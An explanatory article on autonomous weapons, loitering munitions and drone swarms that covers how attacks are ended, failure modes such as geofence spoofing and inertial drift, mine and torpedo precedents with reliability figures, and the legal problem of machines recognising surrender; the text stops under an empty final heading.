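# Autonomous weapons and drone swarms that fail to stop

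## What it means for an autonomous weapon to stop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against objects. Examples include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and drones that circle an area until they detect an enemy radar. According to a 2021 statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the weapon applies force when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user chooses neither the specific target nor the exact time and place of the strike.

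For an autonomous weapon, ending an attack is a separate problem from starting one. A rifleman who sees his target raise both hands can hold his fire. An autonomous weapon stops only if it detects something that its designers or users set as a condition for stopping, or if someone gets an order through to it.

### Degrees of autonomy

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, sorts weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own. The classic example is the Israeli Harpy, which a crew fires from the ground into a target area. It can stay aloft for up to nine hours, scanning for emissions from air-defence radars and diving onto any radar it detects. It is built to wait this long because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid giving away their position.

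A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, in terms that fit this category. A person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could follow the selected target even if the data link failed.

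An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as this kind of weapon, able to run the whole mission while a person watches. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each potential target, so users run the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it could operate autonomously.

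A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. It can have any level of autonomy. Examples include the Harpy and the Turkish Kargu, a small multi-rotor drone that one soldier can carry. The Kargu has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for a little over half an hour.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a person directs the group rather than each drone. STM (2026), the Kargu's manufacturer, announced that 20 Kargus under one operator had struck targets with live warheads at a Turkish exercise on 20 May 2026; STM (2025) had shown a six-drone version the summer before. STM says the swarm has no central control unit and each drone makes its own mission decisions. These are a manufacturer's claims about a staged event, and they leave some doubt about whether a person or the drones chose the targets,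 because STM calls the targets "designated" in one sentence and autonomously detected in another. The announcement lists in-flight mission updates as a feature but describes no procedure for calling off an attack.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the American definition is too broad because it includes anti-radiation missiles and even landmines. (The US directive does exclude mines from its scope.) They call this definition the "standard" view, which the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share, and note that the definition government experts agreed on in Geneva in 2026 largely follows it. Lundgren and Wood also criticise a "demanding" view, such as Britain's former definition, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent and so allowed the government to declare that it had none. The broad definition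 is more useful for the question of stopping, because a weapon needs no sophistication to keep attacking after it should have stopped. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the American wording may change. The definitions given here come from the text of January 2023.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers describe the same differences by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless the person watching intervenes. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene.

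Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones, but usage varies. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) treats "on the loop" as a synonym for semi-autonomous. It classifies a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as out of the loop, even if the gun has an off switch, because the gun both selects and engages targets. It also places the US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop, on the grounds that a human supervisor cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed.

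The Department of Defense's definition suggests a more exact test, which is whether the operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A weapon fails this test if nobody can reach its off switch in time, however the manufacturer describes the switch. A weapon that passes is still autonomous, because it selects its own targets even though a supervisor can stop it.

The official status of the loop phrases is also uncertain. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy. The phrase has since appeared in a revision of targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision uses it to describe current practice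 and envisages a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Outside observers often cannot tell which of these categories a weapon belonged to on a given day. The best-known dispute over this concerns the fighting near Tripoli in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that forces aligned with the Government of National Accord had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters loyal to Khalifa Haftar, using remotely piloted drones, "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Its list of illegal arms transfers to the government side also includes a Harpy.

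The Panel's claim concerned only how the weapons had been programmed. It did not establish that the link was off during any particular strike, though several news outlets took it as the first case of robots killing people on their own. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the Panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone. James Vincent's account for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties", but in the Panel's own text those words follow a sentence about Pantsir air-defence systems and seem to refer to those systems.

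The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel had heavily implied that machine learning selected the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the use of howitzers and long-range missiles in the same engagement made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to Nikkei Asia, as relayed by The EurAsian Times. STM's product page, *KARGU*, also describes the operator as performing the entire strike, on the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Yet in May 2026 Güleryüz praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by the 20-drone swarm. His statement proves little about 2020, since the software may have changed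 a good deal in six years, but it makes the general denial harder to rely on. Nobody has settled the matter, probably because, as Kallenborn remarked, a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually. The answer matters for fighters on the ground because, if STM is right, an operator could have called the drone off until the last moment, whereas no such order could have reached drones flying without a link.

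### One attack, from launch to end

Suppose a crew sends a Harpy-type loitering munition against an air-defence radar, and the munition has a radio link that lets an operator follow it. The attack has six stages, and there is some way to halt it at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What could halt the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The crew enters a search area, a time limit and a target profile, and launches | The crew decides not to launch |
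| Search | The munition flies to the area and circles, scanning | The time limit expires, the munition reaches the edge of its area, or the operator calls it back |
| Identification | The sensor picks up a signal and the software compares it with the profile | The signal does not match, or the operator sees the data and rejects it |
| Selection | The software commits to one of the matching objects | The operator vetoes the choice (in a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator withholds approval) |
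| Engagement | The munition dives | The signal disappears or the operator aborts, while enough height remains to turn away |
| End | The warhead explodes, or the search runs out with no target found | After an explosion, nothing; an unused munition must return, become harmless or destroy itself |

The opportunities to stop an autonomous weapon shrink as the attack goes on, and the last may exist for only a few seconds. When an attack ends also depends on the weapon. A loitering munition is destroyed when it strikes, so it can do no more harm. A sentry gun may begin another engagement as soon as it finishes one, and a swarm may still have nineteen drones in the air after one has struck.

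The right-hand column contains two kinds of entries. Some are termination conditions, which are circumstances, fixed in advance or required by law, in which the weapon must end its attack. To detect them, the weapon needs a working sensor or clock and a rule written beforehand, but no radio. The others are stop commands, which a person sends after launch. These can cover events that nobody foresaw, provided that the person knows what is happening, the signal gets through and the weapon responds. The Department of Defense relies on both in a single clause of its directive, which requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to either terminate it or obtain further operator input.

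"Stop" can mean at least five orders, which the directive does not distinguish. Aborting ends one engagement, but the weapon stays armed and may look for another target. Holding fire means starting no new engagement until further notice, though the weapon keeps flying. Recall brings the drone back, which requires enough battery or fuel for the return and a way to land with a live warhead. Deactivation removes the ability to attack and leaves the weapon wherever it is. Self-destruction removes the weapon as well, but the explosion may hurt someone.

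An operator who confuses these orders might respond to a ceasefire by aborting only the current dive. That protects one target, but the munition may find another a minute later. A ceasefire requires at least an order to hold fire, sent to every weapon in the air.

### Four ways of failing to stop

When a weapon should have stopped and did not, the fault lies in one of four places:

1. **Nobody specified the condition.** In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against one tank formation, the tanks scatter before it arrives, and nothing settles whether it may hunt them singly.
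2. **The weapon had the condition but did not recognise it.** A drone with instructions to spare surrendering soldiers classifies a man with raised hands as a man aiming a weapon.
3. **The stop command did not arrive.** The operator sends an abort, and enemy jamming drowns the signal.
4. **The command arrived but had no effect.** The drone receives an order to hold fire, and a software fault leaves its attack routine running.

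The Department of Defense's glossary lists causes of failure, including jamming, decoys, coding errors, degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Most of them fit somewhere in this scheme, but the same cause can lead to different kinds of failure. A coding error, for instance, can keep a weapon from recognizing a surrender or responding to an abort order. An order that reaches a munition too late in its dive belongs to the fourth kind, even if every component works. In the first kind, too, the weapon may perform exactly as designed, in which case repairing it would not help.

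An unlawful strike can look like a failure to stop even when the weapon's stopping mechanism works and the crime is the commander's order. For example, a commander may order a strike on a working hospital, and the weapon may carry it out within every limit it was given. It would have responded to an abort command, but nobody sent one.

A weapon may also hit the wrong target while staying inside its area and time limit, with no stop command outstanding. The Department of Defense would call this an unintended engagement, meaning any use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. Kallenborn gives the example of a child walking down a street. A radar-seeking munition is unlikely to mistake the child for a radar, but a camera-guided one might classify the child as a soldier. A better abort system would not prevent this targeting error unless a person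 saw the mistake in time. But if the weapon was also instructed to break off whenever civilians were present, the same mistake would be a failure of the second kind, so an investigator would need to know the weapon's instructions to tell the two cases apart.

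## Limits set before launch

The simplest termination conditions do not require the weapon to interpret what it sees. A drone can stop searching after 40 minutes, or turn back at a river whose coordinates it has stored, without being able to recognise a civilian. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that people decide in advance how long a loitering weapon may search, over what area and for what category of target. The category limit is only as reliable as the weapon's ability to classify what its sensors detect. Time and area limits are numbers the weapon can check without classifying anything, and designers can add others of the same kind.

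| Limit | How the weapon applies it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A timer starts at launch and ends the search when it runs out | An onboard clock |
| Area (a geofence) | Software keeps comparing the drone's computed position with a stored boundary | A satellite receiver, usually with motion sensors as a back-up |
| Number of attacks | A counter drops with each firing and blocks the next one at zero | A correct count, and a rule for what counts as one attack |
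| Fuel or battery | The drone turns for home at a set reserve, and comes down when nothing is left | A fuel gauge or voltage sensor |
| Self-destruction | A timer or slow fuze sets off the warhead | A clock or delay, and a detonator that works |
| Self-deactivation | The weapon permanently disables its own fuze, or a battery that the fuze needs runs flat | A switch and a clock, or battery chemistry |

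A time limit is the most dependable limit to set before launch, because the weapon can measure time without any outside signal. Even a cheap quartz clock with an error of 100 parts per million will be off by only about three seconds after nine hours, the longest flight of a Harpy. Position is much harder to measure. A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm but not how long the weapon stays active. A sentry gun with one attack left can wait for weeks before using it.

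### Drifting mines and stray torpedoes

Navies had to deal with weapons that nobody could call back long before there were drones. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whether the ship is a battleship or a neutral freighter. The states that signed Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907 accepted that they could not yet ban such mines, and restricted them instead. Article I, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids three things:

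- laying unanchored contact mines, unless they go dead within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them;
- laying anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- using torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

The time limit for unanchored mines starts when the user loses control, not when the mine enters the water. The rule for anchored mines depends on a physical event, which a designer can detect with a switch held in place by the pull of the mooring cable. The torpedo rule is harder to apply because a torpedo with a contact fuze cannot detect a miss. Its designer has to use something measurable instead, such as the length of the run.

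The rest of the convention is weaker. Belligerents promise to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but the convention does not specify how long. States that did not yet own mines of the required kind had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the treaty record *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It binds the parties to a war only if every belligerent has joined it. Partly for this reason, it has never strictly applied in any war since, according to a legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which can react to a ship without touching it. The same history concludes that the convention has nonetheless influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

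### The torpedo that sank USS *Tang*

On the night of 24 October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired her last torpedo at a crippled Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew had just spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes. They inspected the gyroscopes and saw that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first torpedo ran straight. The second curved sharply to the left, circled back and hit *Tang* near the stern about 20 seconds after leaving the tube. Nine men survived. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* records that 22 of the 24 torpedoes fired on that patrol hit enemy ships, so the crew had no warning from either the inspection or the torpedo type's record.

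The torpedo's safety limit worked. A small propeller in the exploder turned as water flowed past it and armed the warhead after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds, of running. But the mechanism measured how far the torpedo had run through the water, while the crew's safety depended on how far it was from the submarine. At 29 knots, the torpedo covered roughly 325 yards in its 20-second run. Because it ended close to where it began, on these figures it was never more than about 160 yards from *Tang*, even though it had run far enough to arm.

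The Hague rule would not have helped either. Disarming a torpedo at the end of its run is a reasonable way to comply, but this torpedo still had most of its run left. *Tang* could have been saved by a limit on direction, which would stop or disarm a torpedo that turned too far from its firing course. The U.S. Navy was developing an "anti-circular-run device" when it wrote the report. Such a device would need its own direction sensor, because if it shared a gyroscope with the steering, a faulty gyroscope would make both fail.

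*Tang* was probably not the only case, as there is evidence that the submarine *Tullibee* sank the same way seven months earlier. In *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, Cox (2017) writes that the Navy never completely stopped the older Mark 14 torpedo from running in circles. He adds that the Navy never tested a production model against an actual target before the war, partly because torpedoes were expensive.

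### How a geofence fails

A geofence has a weakness similar to that of the torpedo's arming limit. The software compares the drone's position, as computed by the navigation system, with a boundary that somebody typed in, and either can be wrong.

Typing errors can be large. If a crew enters a latitude of 33 degrees 50 minutes as 33.50 in a field that expects decimal degrees, the fence moves 20 minutes of latitude, or about 37 kilometres, to the south. Software can reject a fence beyond the drone's range, and a crew that sees the boundary drawn on a map will catch most errors of this size. A fence that is one street too wide is harder to notice. Time limits can also be mistyped, as when someone enters 900 minutes instead of 90.

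An enemy can interfere with satellite positioning in two ways, jamming and spoofing. A jammer drowns out the faint satellite signals, so the receiver reports that it has no position, and the software can follow whatever rule its designers wrote for that case. A spoofer sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position that looks normal. If the false position is 5 kilometres west of the true one, the drone can fly up to 5 kilometres beyond its eastern boundary while every check still places it inside. Spoofing can also defend a city by leading incoming drones astray, so a successful defence may send an armed drone over a place that its users never meant to search.

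Without satellite signals, a drone can fall back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its movements, and software adds these up from the last known position, so small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is a thousandth of gravity, a plausible figure for a cheap sensor, the estimated position is off by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. With a sensor twenty times more accurate, it would be off by about 90 metres after ten minutes. Gyroscope errors cause further drift.

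The cautious design shrinks the permitted area as uncertainty about the drone's position grows, and stops the attack when no permitted area remains. With the cheap sensor, a drone at the centre of a box 3 kilometres wide would have to stop after about nine minutes. This is safe, but it lets an enemy end the attack by jamming, so a commander may prefer a drone that carries on. A time limit is a useful but coarse second barrier, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour with half an hour left may come down anywhere within 50 kilometres.

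A limit can also become wrong while every component works. Suppose a crew gives a munition six hours over a valley because the enemy radar there may stay silent for most of the day. In the second hour, friendly troops enter the valley with their own radar, and the munition attacks them while still within its set area and time. A shorter time limit would have prevented this, but the munition would then miss an enemy radar that switched on late. The US directive refers to the time and area that commanders intend, but the weapon stores only the numbers entered before launch.

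### Thirty days and 120 days

The law on land mines contains the most exact limits of this kind. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, distinguishes three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation, in the protocol's narrow sense, makes it inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a component such as a battery.

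For anti-vehicle mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol asks for the thing that a commander really wants. As far as feasible, such a mine must stop working when it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". No mine can detect that moment. For scattered anti-personnel mines the Technical Annex sets figures instead:

- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid;
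- each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

The same figures apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. A mine can meet them without a near-perfect mechanism. If self-destruction fails in one mine out of ten, and the battery outlasts its limit in one out of a hundred, one mine in a thousand stays live. This works only if the two failures are independent, which is why the back-up relies on a battery running flat and not on a second explosive device.

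The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' official status record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, and its definition of a mine does not cover a drone in flight. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons has its own deactivation clause.

### What one in a thousand means

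Suppose an armed force scatters 500 munitions that exactly meet the 120-day standard. The expected number still live after 120 days is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5. If failures are independent, the chance that all 500 are dead is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one is still live, and nobody would know which. The looser 30-day limit for self-destruction allows as many as 50 to remain.

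Failures can be correlated. If one 500-weapon shipment in a thousand contains only faulty batteries, the expected number of live weapons per shipment is 0.5, but 999 shipments would leave none and the other would leave 500 on the ground.

Proving such a rate is expensive because it takes thousands of trials. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one munition in a thousand fails, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, the chance of a run that long without a failure would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If one munition fails during the programme, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700 trials. According to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, the US Department of Defense put the reliability of self-destruction in its mines at 99.99%, and that of the battery back-up at over 99.999%.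 Proving these figures directly would take about 30,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

Even a long series of trials proves little if it does not resemble combat. The M85, a small bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, has an impact fuze and a self-destruct device in case that fuze fails. Most references gave it a failure rate below 1%. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled with M85s in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

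They give two reasons for the gap that also matter for other weapons. Testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always works, so they hardly tested the self-destruct device. In combat, the fuze and the self-destruct device often failed together, because the shock of ejection crushed some fuzes, and excessive spin or collisions damaged others, before either system could arm. Multiplying the two failure rates, as one can for a mine with an independent battery, would therefore have given the wrong answer.

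One limit of the study is that its publisher, Norwegian People's Aid, clears unexploded munitions and opposes exemptions for bomblets that self-destruct. But the method was conservative, since it left out cases where a whole shell had failed to open properly. King and colleagues also found that the M85 did markedly better than American bomblets without self-destruction, though they could not tell how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release*, which accompanies a new issue of the study, adds that even if all the bomblets used in southern Lebanon had met the 1% standard, they would have left roughly 40,000 duds.

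The evidence on American mines in the 1991 Gulf War is more contested. US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. At the claimed reliability, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. According to POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, the contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977. If that count is right, at least 1.7% of the mines failed, which is 170 times the claimed rate. The Department of Defense called the contractor's report inaccurate. GAO replied that the department had supplied no data to contradict GAO's main finding that a very large number of duds lay on the battlefield. Not every dud is a live mine, so the count is better evidence of how often self-destruction failed than of how often the battery back-up failed.

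Tests can also overstate how often a weapon fails. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* describes rockets that had a 23% dud rate when the Army tested them after cooling them to –25°F. The Army had not retested them at temperatures like those in the desert.

Unlike a mine maker, a drone maker can test a deactivation circuit repeatedly on a bench without destroying anything, so 3,000 trials of the electronics are affordable. But self-deactivation matters most when a drone has hit a tree, lost half its wiring and landed in a ditch, and bench tests do not reproduce those conditions.

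### Whether short battery life already solves the problem

One might object that small drones don't need these limits because they run out of power so soon. A Kargu flies for little more than half an hour, and no software fault, including one in its geofence or timer, can keep it in the air after its power runs out.

A quadcopter's battery limits the danger in flight to a short period, although half an hour is still long enough for soldiers to surrender or for a family to walk into the search area. After landing, the battery can power the fuze for much longer, because the fuze needs far less power than the motors. For example, a drone with a 100 watt-hour battery that uses 200 watts to stay up flies for under half an hour and lands with perhaps a tenth of its charge left. If the fuze and its sensor draw a tenth of a watt, those 10 watt-hours last for 100 hours. A designer can avoid this by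 powering the fuze from a capacitor that drains within minutes of landing.

Long-range loitering munitions weaken the objection further. A Harpy can stay up for nine hours, long enough for a ceasefire to begin or the front to move. These munitions may also burn fuel in flight and run their electronics from a separate battery, in which case running out of fuel does not make the warhead safe.

The objection mostly fails at sea, because an explosive boat that has used up its fuel still floats. If it explodes on contact, it is in effect a drifting mine. The one-hour rule of 1907 may not cover it, since the boat's makers would call it a vessel or a missile, but it is as dangerous to a passing freighter as a mine would be. Such a boat can also shut off its engine and wait, using almost no energy.

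Mines are the extreme case because they need no energy to stay in place. The back-up battery in an American self-destructing mine may take up to 120 days to run down, and GAO notes that mines without self-destruction stay active for years.

Energy therefore limits an attack only when the weapon uses a lot of it to stay in position, as it does when hovering but not when floating or lying on the ground. A quadcopter can stop hovering during a mission, land beside a road, switch off its motors and watch for vehicles. It may then have power for days, and only a timer that its crew set before launch would end the ambush sooner.

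## Recognising surrender, injury, civilians and ceasefires

The law of war requires attackers to stop in several situations, such as when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. In each, the weapon or a person watching through its camera has to interpret what is happening. A timer that ends the weapon's search does not protect a soldier who surrenders ten minutes before it runs out.

### Three rules on when to stop

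The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 40 prohibits denying quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. The ban covers how a commander plans and runs an operation, so a commander can break it before any weapon has found a target.

Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. People have this status if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose it if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The article also covers people whom the attacker "should" have recognised as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not always an excuse. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, notes that the statute of the International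 Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill or wound a combatant who has surrendered.

Michael Cottier explains in a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network that the rule covers the time between laying down arms and coming into the enemy's power. An autonomous drone would meet surrendering soldiers mostly during that time, because it cannot take anyone into custody.

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent. If a pilot is watching the target through a camera, it is clearly the pilot. But if a drone flies without a link, nobody learns anything from it after launch. One could conclude that the duty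 never arises, or that launching such a drone evades it. Some campaigners use the second view to argue for a ban.

### What a sensor would have to detect

**Surrender.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines surrender as clearly expressing an intention to stop fighting by raising one's hands, throwing away one's weapons, raising a white flag "or in any other suitable fashion". A designer can train software to recognise the first three signals, but can't list every signal the last phrase covers. A wounded man, for example, may be able to lift only one arm. Russian soldiers have held up written messages to Ukrainian drones, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, a Romanian report based on a Business Insider story.

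*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by two American officers who teach law, explains that the law prescribes no particular method of surrendering, but the person surrendering must make that intention clear. A weapon's software may fail to recognise a signal that any human onlooker would understand.

**Injury.** A wounded soldier who can still shoot is not protected from attack, so the sensor would have to detect whether someone is unable to defend himself. In a thermal image, an unconscious casualty, a sleeping soldier and a sniper lying still are all warm, horizontal shapes, but the law protects only the casualty. Soldiers sometimes pretend to be badly hurt or dead. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists feigned injury as an example of perfidy, which means abusing the law's protection to kill, injure or capture an enemy.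 A soldier on foot can shout at a motionless man or go closer and look for a weapon under him, while a small drone's camera shows him only from above.

**Civilians.** Civilians wear no common sign. The protocol defines them as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain similar groups, and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Software therefore needs good evidence that someone is a lawful target, not just an absence of signs that they are a civilian. Carrying a gun is not proof, because the protocol allows civil-defence workers to carry handguns for self-defence. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it afterwards. Whether an attack is lawful may therefore depend on something outside the image or in the past. For example, a man filling in a hole beside a road may have buried a mine or repaired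 a water pipe, and a drone that arrives a minute later cannot see which he did.

**Excessive harm.** This condition compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. A camera can help to estimate the harm, though it can't detect people under a roof. The military advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the morning of an offensive but very little once the commander cancels it. A drone that took off before the cancellation still has the old value stored.

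All four conditions are also hard to recognise because image-recognition software can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Suppose developers train a detector on volunteers raising their arms in a sunny field, filmed from the side. In combat, the same software may have to work at dusk, through smoke and on people in snow camouflage. The camera may also point straight down, so that a man with raised arms appears as little more than a head, two hands and shoulders.

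### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, made the most detailed case that surrender is a special problem for autonomous weapons. He grants that machines may learn to distinguish military from civilian objects, at least in some settings. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong, as well as unlawful, to attack people who have clearly indicated that they surrender.
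2. To notice a surrender, a machine has to perceive what people are doing, which is harder than perceiving what they are.
3. The signals vary between countries and between types of unit, so the machine has to recognise an intention and not just a gesture. Sparrow counts three intentions in a surrender: to stop fighting and submit, to let the enemy know this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.
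4. Some soldiers fake surrender, so the machine must also tell real intentions from pretended ones. If it can't, soldiers can raise their hands whenever it approaches and start fighting again when it leaves.
5. Machines will probably be unable to do this reliably in many settings for years, perhaps decades.
6. It is therefore hard to justify using them where they are likely to meet surrendering people, unless somebody else can do the checking.

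One of Sparrow's own examples shows how much the tasks in the second premise differ. He suggests that a machine might identify an enemy soldier as a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a soldier who has just dropped his rifle at his feet is still within half a metre of it, so a machine using this rule would classify him as an armed enemy as he surrenders.

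The premise about perception is the most dated. In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best systems could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light, but ordinary phones can now track a person's arms in video. Software has also become much better at interpreting whole scenes, although a cheap drone may not have the computing power to run the best of it. The premise about faked surrender is less dated, because the evidence that would expose a fake may not be in the picture.

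Sparrow proposed three possible standards for how reliable the machine must be. It might have to perform as well as soldiers actually do in combat, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He did not choose between them, but he expected that machines would not meet even the lowest for some time.

He also considers four ways around the problem:

- **A person approves every attack.** This needs a working link and enough time, and it gives up the main advantages of autonomy.
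- **The weapon attacks only some things, or uses weaker munitions.** It might attack only other unmanned machines, only troops who are firing, or only the enemy's guns. Troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Disabling a gun can kill its crew, and "non-lethal" weapons sometimes kill too.
- **Soldiers carry a radio beacon that signals surrender.** Militias are unlikely to have them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender.
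- **Armed forces use the weapon only in suitable kinds of warfare.** A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, which software might plausibly recognise. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag.

Sparrow thinks the last option is the most promising, though it would keep such weapons out of most infantry fighting.

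He then asks whether a commander may ever use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. He compares some uses to firing a torpedo, which can run for up to forty minutes. If the crew checks before firing that the target ship has not surrendered, and it surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime. He calls this a "tight leash". On a "long leash", the weapon searches a wide area for a long time and strikes a target that nobody has looked at.

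Sparrow sees two objections to a long leash. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person in danger, in which case a low average risk is not enough. Second, sending a weapon to which nobody can surrender may amount to denying quarter. This depends on whether a commander must keep surrender possible or merely avoid ruling it out on purpose. Sparrow says he remains "conflicted".

Commanders can partly control how long and how widely a weapon searches on its own. A Harpy can search for much longer and over a much larger area than a Kargu, but a commander can restrict either one with a tighter time limit or a smaller search area. Neither limit protects a soldier who surrenders inside the search area before the time limit expires.

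### Whether machines can afford to wait

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots have an advantage here because they have no lives to protect and can hold their fire until the situation is clear, even if the delay gets them destroyed. Soldiers have a reason to shoot when in doubt, since hesitating may get them killed. Sparrow sets out three standards and names Arkin as a defender of the lowest. On that view, once machines spare protected people as reliably as soldiers actually do, using them kills no additional innocent people, and any further improvement saves lives.

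Experience in Ukraine supports the premise that using robots reduces the risk to soldiers. Oleg Fedorishin, research director of the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, points out that a Russian who pretends to surrender may attack the soldiers who come to collect him, or set off a grenade. If he does that to a robot, Fedorishin says in Antena 3's report, he destroys "some metal and that's it". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), a group of experts that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a similar rule, under which a weapon would delay its attack wherever a person had time to decide, until urgent safety reasons forced an automatic response.

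But how long a machine can wait depends on its type. A ground robot can sit outside a building for hours, but a loitering munition with two minutes of battery left must strike or be lost, and its users may have programmed it to strike. Waiting also only helps if it produces new information. If the software cannot interpret a man's raised hand, it may do no better after watching the hand for five minutes.

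Article 41 requires captors to release prisoners when unusual conditions of combat prevent their evacuation. A soldier who surrenders to a drone may well end up back with his unit if no troops are near enough to collect him. Sparrow notes that soldiers who knew this might surrender to every drone that passed. Armies might then treat all surrenders to machines as fake, which he thinks would be disastrous.

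### Whether soldiers do any better

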